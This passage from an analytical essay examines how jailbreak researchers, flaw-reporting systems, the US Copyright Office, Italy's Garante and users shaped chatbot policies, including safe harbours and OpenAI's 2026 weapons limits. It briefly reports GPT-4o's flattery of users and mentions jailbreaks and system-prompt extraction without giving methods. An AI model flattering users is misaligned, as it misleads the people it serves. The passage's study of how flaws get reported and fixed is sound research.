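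Most jailbreaking communities would gain little from either promise. The legal promise would cover hobbyists as well as professors, but only if they reported a jailbreak privately and waited before publishing the details. People on r/ChatGPTJailbreak usually shared a prompt so that others could use it. Academics would also find it much easier to get approval through universities.

The proposal had one early success. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. Longpre and colleagues are not neutral about their own influence, but the change was specific and closely matched their request. It is good evidence that outsiders can change a company's rules by approaching it privately. But these outsiders included well-known researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and OpenAI may have been more willing to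 read their draft than a stranger's email.

### The copyright decision

A company's promise can't protect testers from every law. Section 1201 of American copyright law bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which could include a chatbot's software. Every three years the government considers temporary exemptions. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let people test generative AI for bias and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, supported an exemption for research into AI's trustworthiness, as did a group of academics that included several of Longpre's co-authors.

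The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption that October, mainly because the law probably did not forbid the research. Unlike a password, which controls access to a program, a chatbot's safeguards let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts. The chatbot processes a jailbreak prompt like any other and gives an answer the company didn't want, but the prompt doesn't disable the safeguards. On this view, jailbreaking probably doesn't violate section 1201, though it may violate the company's terms.

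The Office also found no evidence that the law had stopped anyone's research. Southen had lost accounts at Midjourney, but he opened new ones and finished his project. The Office cited studies that had tested jailbreaks on several companies' chatbots without reported trouble, including the survey by Shen and colleagues. It noted that Longpre and colleagues gave no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201.

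This standard is hard to meet because research that never happened leaves little trace. The Office wanted something more concrete than general statements about fear, though it did not insist on actual threats of legal action. It also worried that an exemption could imply that similar research outside the exemption's terms was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these requests, disagreed on one point. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption. By that reasoning, the user who got Bing to reveal its instructions in February 2023 might have broken the law.

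The decision was only a partial defeat for testers, because it gives them an official opinion that ordinary jailbreak prompts are unlikely to violate section 1201. The Office also called their research valuable and said they could apply again in the next round with more evidence. But the opinion doesn't help someone whose account a company has closed, which seems from the record to be the more common problem. The Office attributed researchers' difficulties to companies' control over their own systems.

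### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Companies could therefore solve much of the problem themselves, but few had done so. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for AI research and policy (HAI), found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a broader proposal that Longpre and many of the same researchers made that year. Besides legal protection, they wanted a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to record known flaws and developers' responses. A shared record would be useful because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. For example, the prompt that security researchers used on Grok in July 2026 had already worked on ChatGPT.

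Longpre told Stanford HAI that people currently either email a flaw to the developer and hear no more, or publicise it on social media, and that neither approach ensures a fix. He is right, but public posting is the stronger of the two. Public posts helped get GPT-4o's flattery reversed within days, while most of the organisations that received the private report by Shen and colleagues did not acknowledge it. To work as well as public posting, a private system would need a way to pressure companies. The proposed centre could do this by publishing which flaws a developer had left unfixed.

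Parts of these proposals now exist. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026), the platform Twitter used for its bias bounty, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbour covers unexpected behaviour as well as security flaws. The US Justice Department had promised in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer said that promise did not necessarily cover all AI research.

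The new standard is voluntary. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which both had their own arrangements, responded when CyberScoop asked for comment. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and decides which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to coordinate the timing. This condition is more reasonable than the publication ban in OpenAI's first bounty, but Anthropic still defines good-faith research as a search for reportable vulnerabilities.

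In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It lets anyone report a flaw or incident involving any general-purpose AI system and send the same report to several organisations. Its developers first examined 12 existing reporting systems and found recurring problems, including forms that were hard to find and did not make clear what they accepted (*FLARE-AI*). They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

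Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to FLARE-AI, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that many flaws have probably gone unreported and that reports of others often reach only one company. FLARE-AI could help with both problems, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Brooks could have used a form like this to describe a month of conversations instead of rating one reply, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to read his report.

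### Do regulators matter more than users?

All these channels depend on a company choosing to listen. Regulators and courts can force it to act, so they might have influenced changes to chatbot policies more than users did.

The clearest test came in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, had already acted against Replika. Eight weeks later, on 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a data breach on 20 March.

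In April the Garante told OpenAI what it had to do by the end of the month to get the order lifted. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. This check was weak because a child could lie. The Garante had set later deadlines for a better one.

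The Italian regulator, the Garante, caused most of these changes. They matched its demands, OpenAI made them just before the deadline, and the company could not resume service in Italy without satisfying the regulator. No user community had comparable power over OpenAI at the time.

Users played a smaller part in the case. The breach had become public when people posted screenshots on Reddit and Twitter showing the titles of strangers' conversations. They gave the regulator one of its reasons for acting, but its objections about training data and children did not depend on their posts. There is no sign that these users wanted Italy to lose access to ChatGPT.

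The cause of another privacy control is less clear. On 25 April OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of its training data. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said the change came from months of work, not from the Italian order. This is plausible because OpenAI had already stopped training on API customers' data by default on 1 March. The order may have sped up the release, but OpenAI probably already had the idea.

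The limits on weapons information that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 are a harder case. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless and the user has shown no violent intent. It will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, and will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail the harm different attacks caused. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

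OpenAI said the limits were meant to prevent real-world violence. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, had described how it develops such rules and mentioned advice from psychologists, psychiatrists, and experts on civil liberties and law enforcement. The company also said it changes its safeguards in response to "observed usage", so users may have influenced the limits through what they typed into ChatGPT, without asking for any new rule.

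Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) connects the limits to growing scrutiny of chatbots' risks to young people and of companies' role in detecting threats. Outside pressure is therefore a likely cause, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in Italy, where a regulator issued a list of demands with a deadline. Lawsuits may also have contributed, since OpenAI already faced several over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. Expert advice and the company's own monitoring could explain the limits too. Little evidence suggests that a user community campaigned for them.

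These two cases support the view that regulators and experts matter more when a company adds protections, especially for children. The cases don't explain why Microsoft raised Bing's first conversation limit or why OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. No regulator had demanded either change, and paying customers had a strong reason to demand GPT-4o's return. Pressure from regulators is also easier to identify than pressure from users, because regulators usually publish their reasons.

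Users could now also campaign against the October limits. OpenAI says it restricts details of past attacks whatever the user's reason for asking, even if those details are available elsewhere online. A historian or novelist could therefore get the same refusal as someone planning to imitate an attack. Adults whom the company's age prediction system misclassifies as teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons until they confirm their age.

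OpenAI has promised to publish a report on how well its safeguards work in early 2027 and every six months after that. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company has not committed to publishing how many conversations ChatGPT ends automatically or how often it misjudges users' ages. Without these figures, outsiders will have to rely largely on users' screenshots to judge whether the new limits are too strict.
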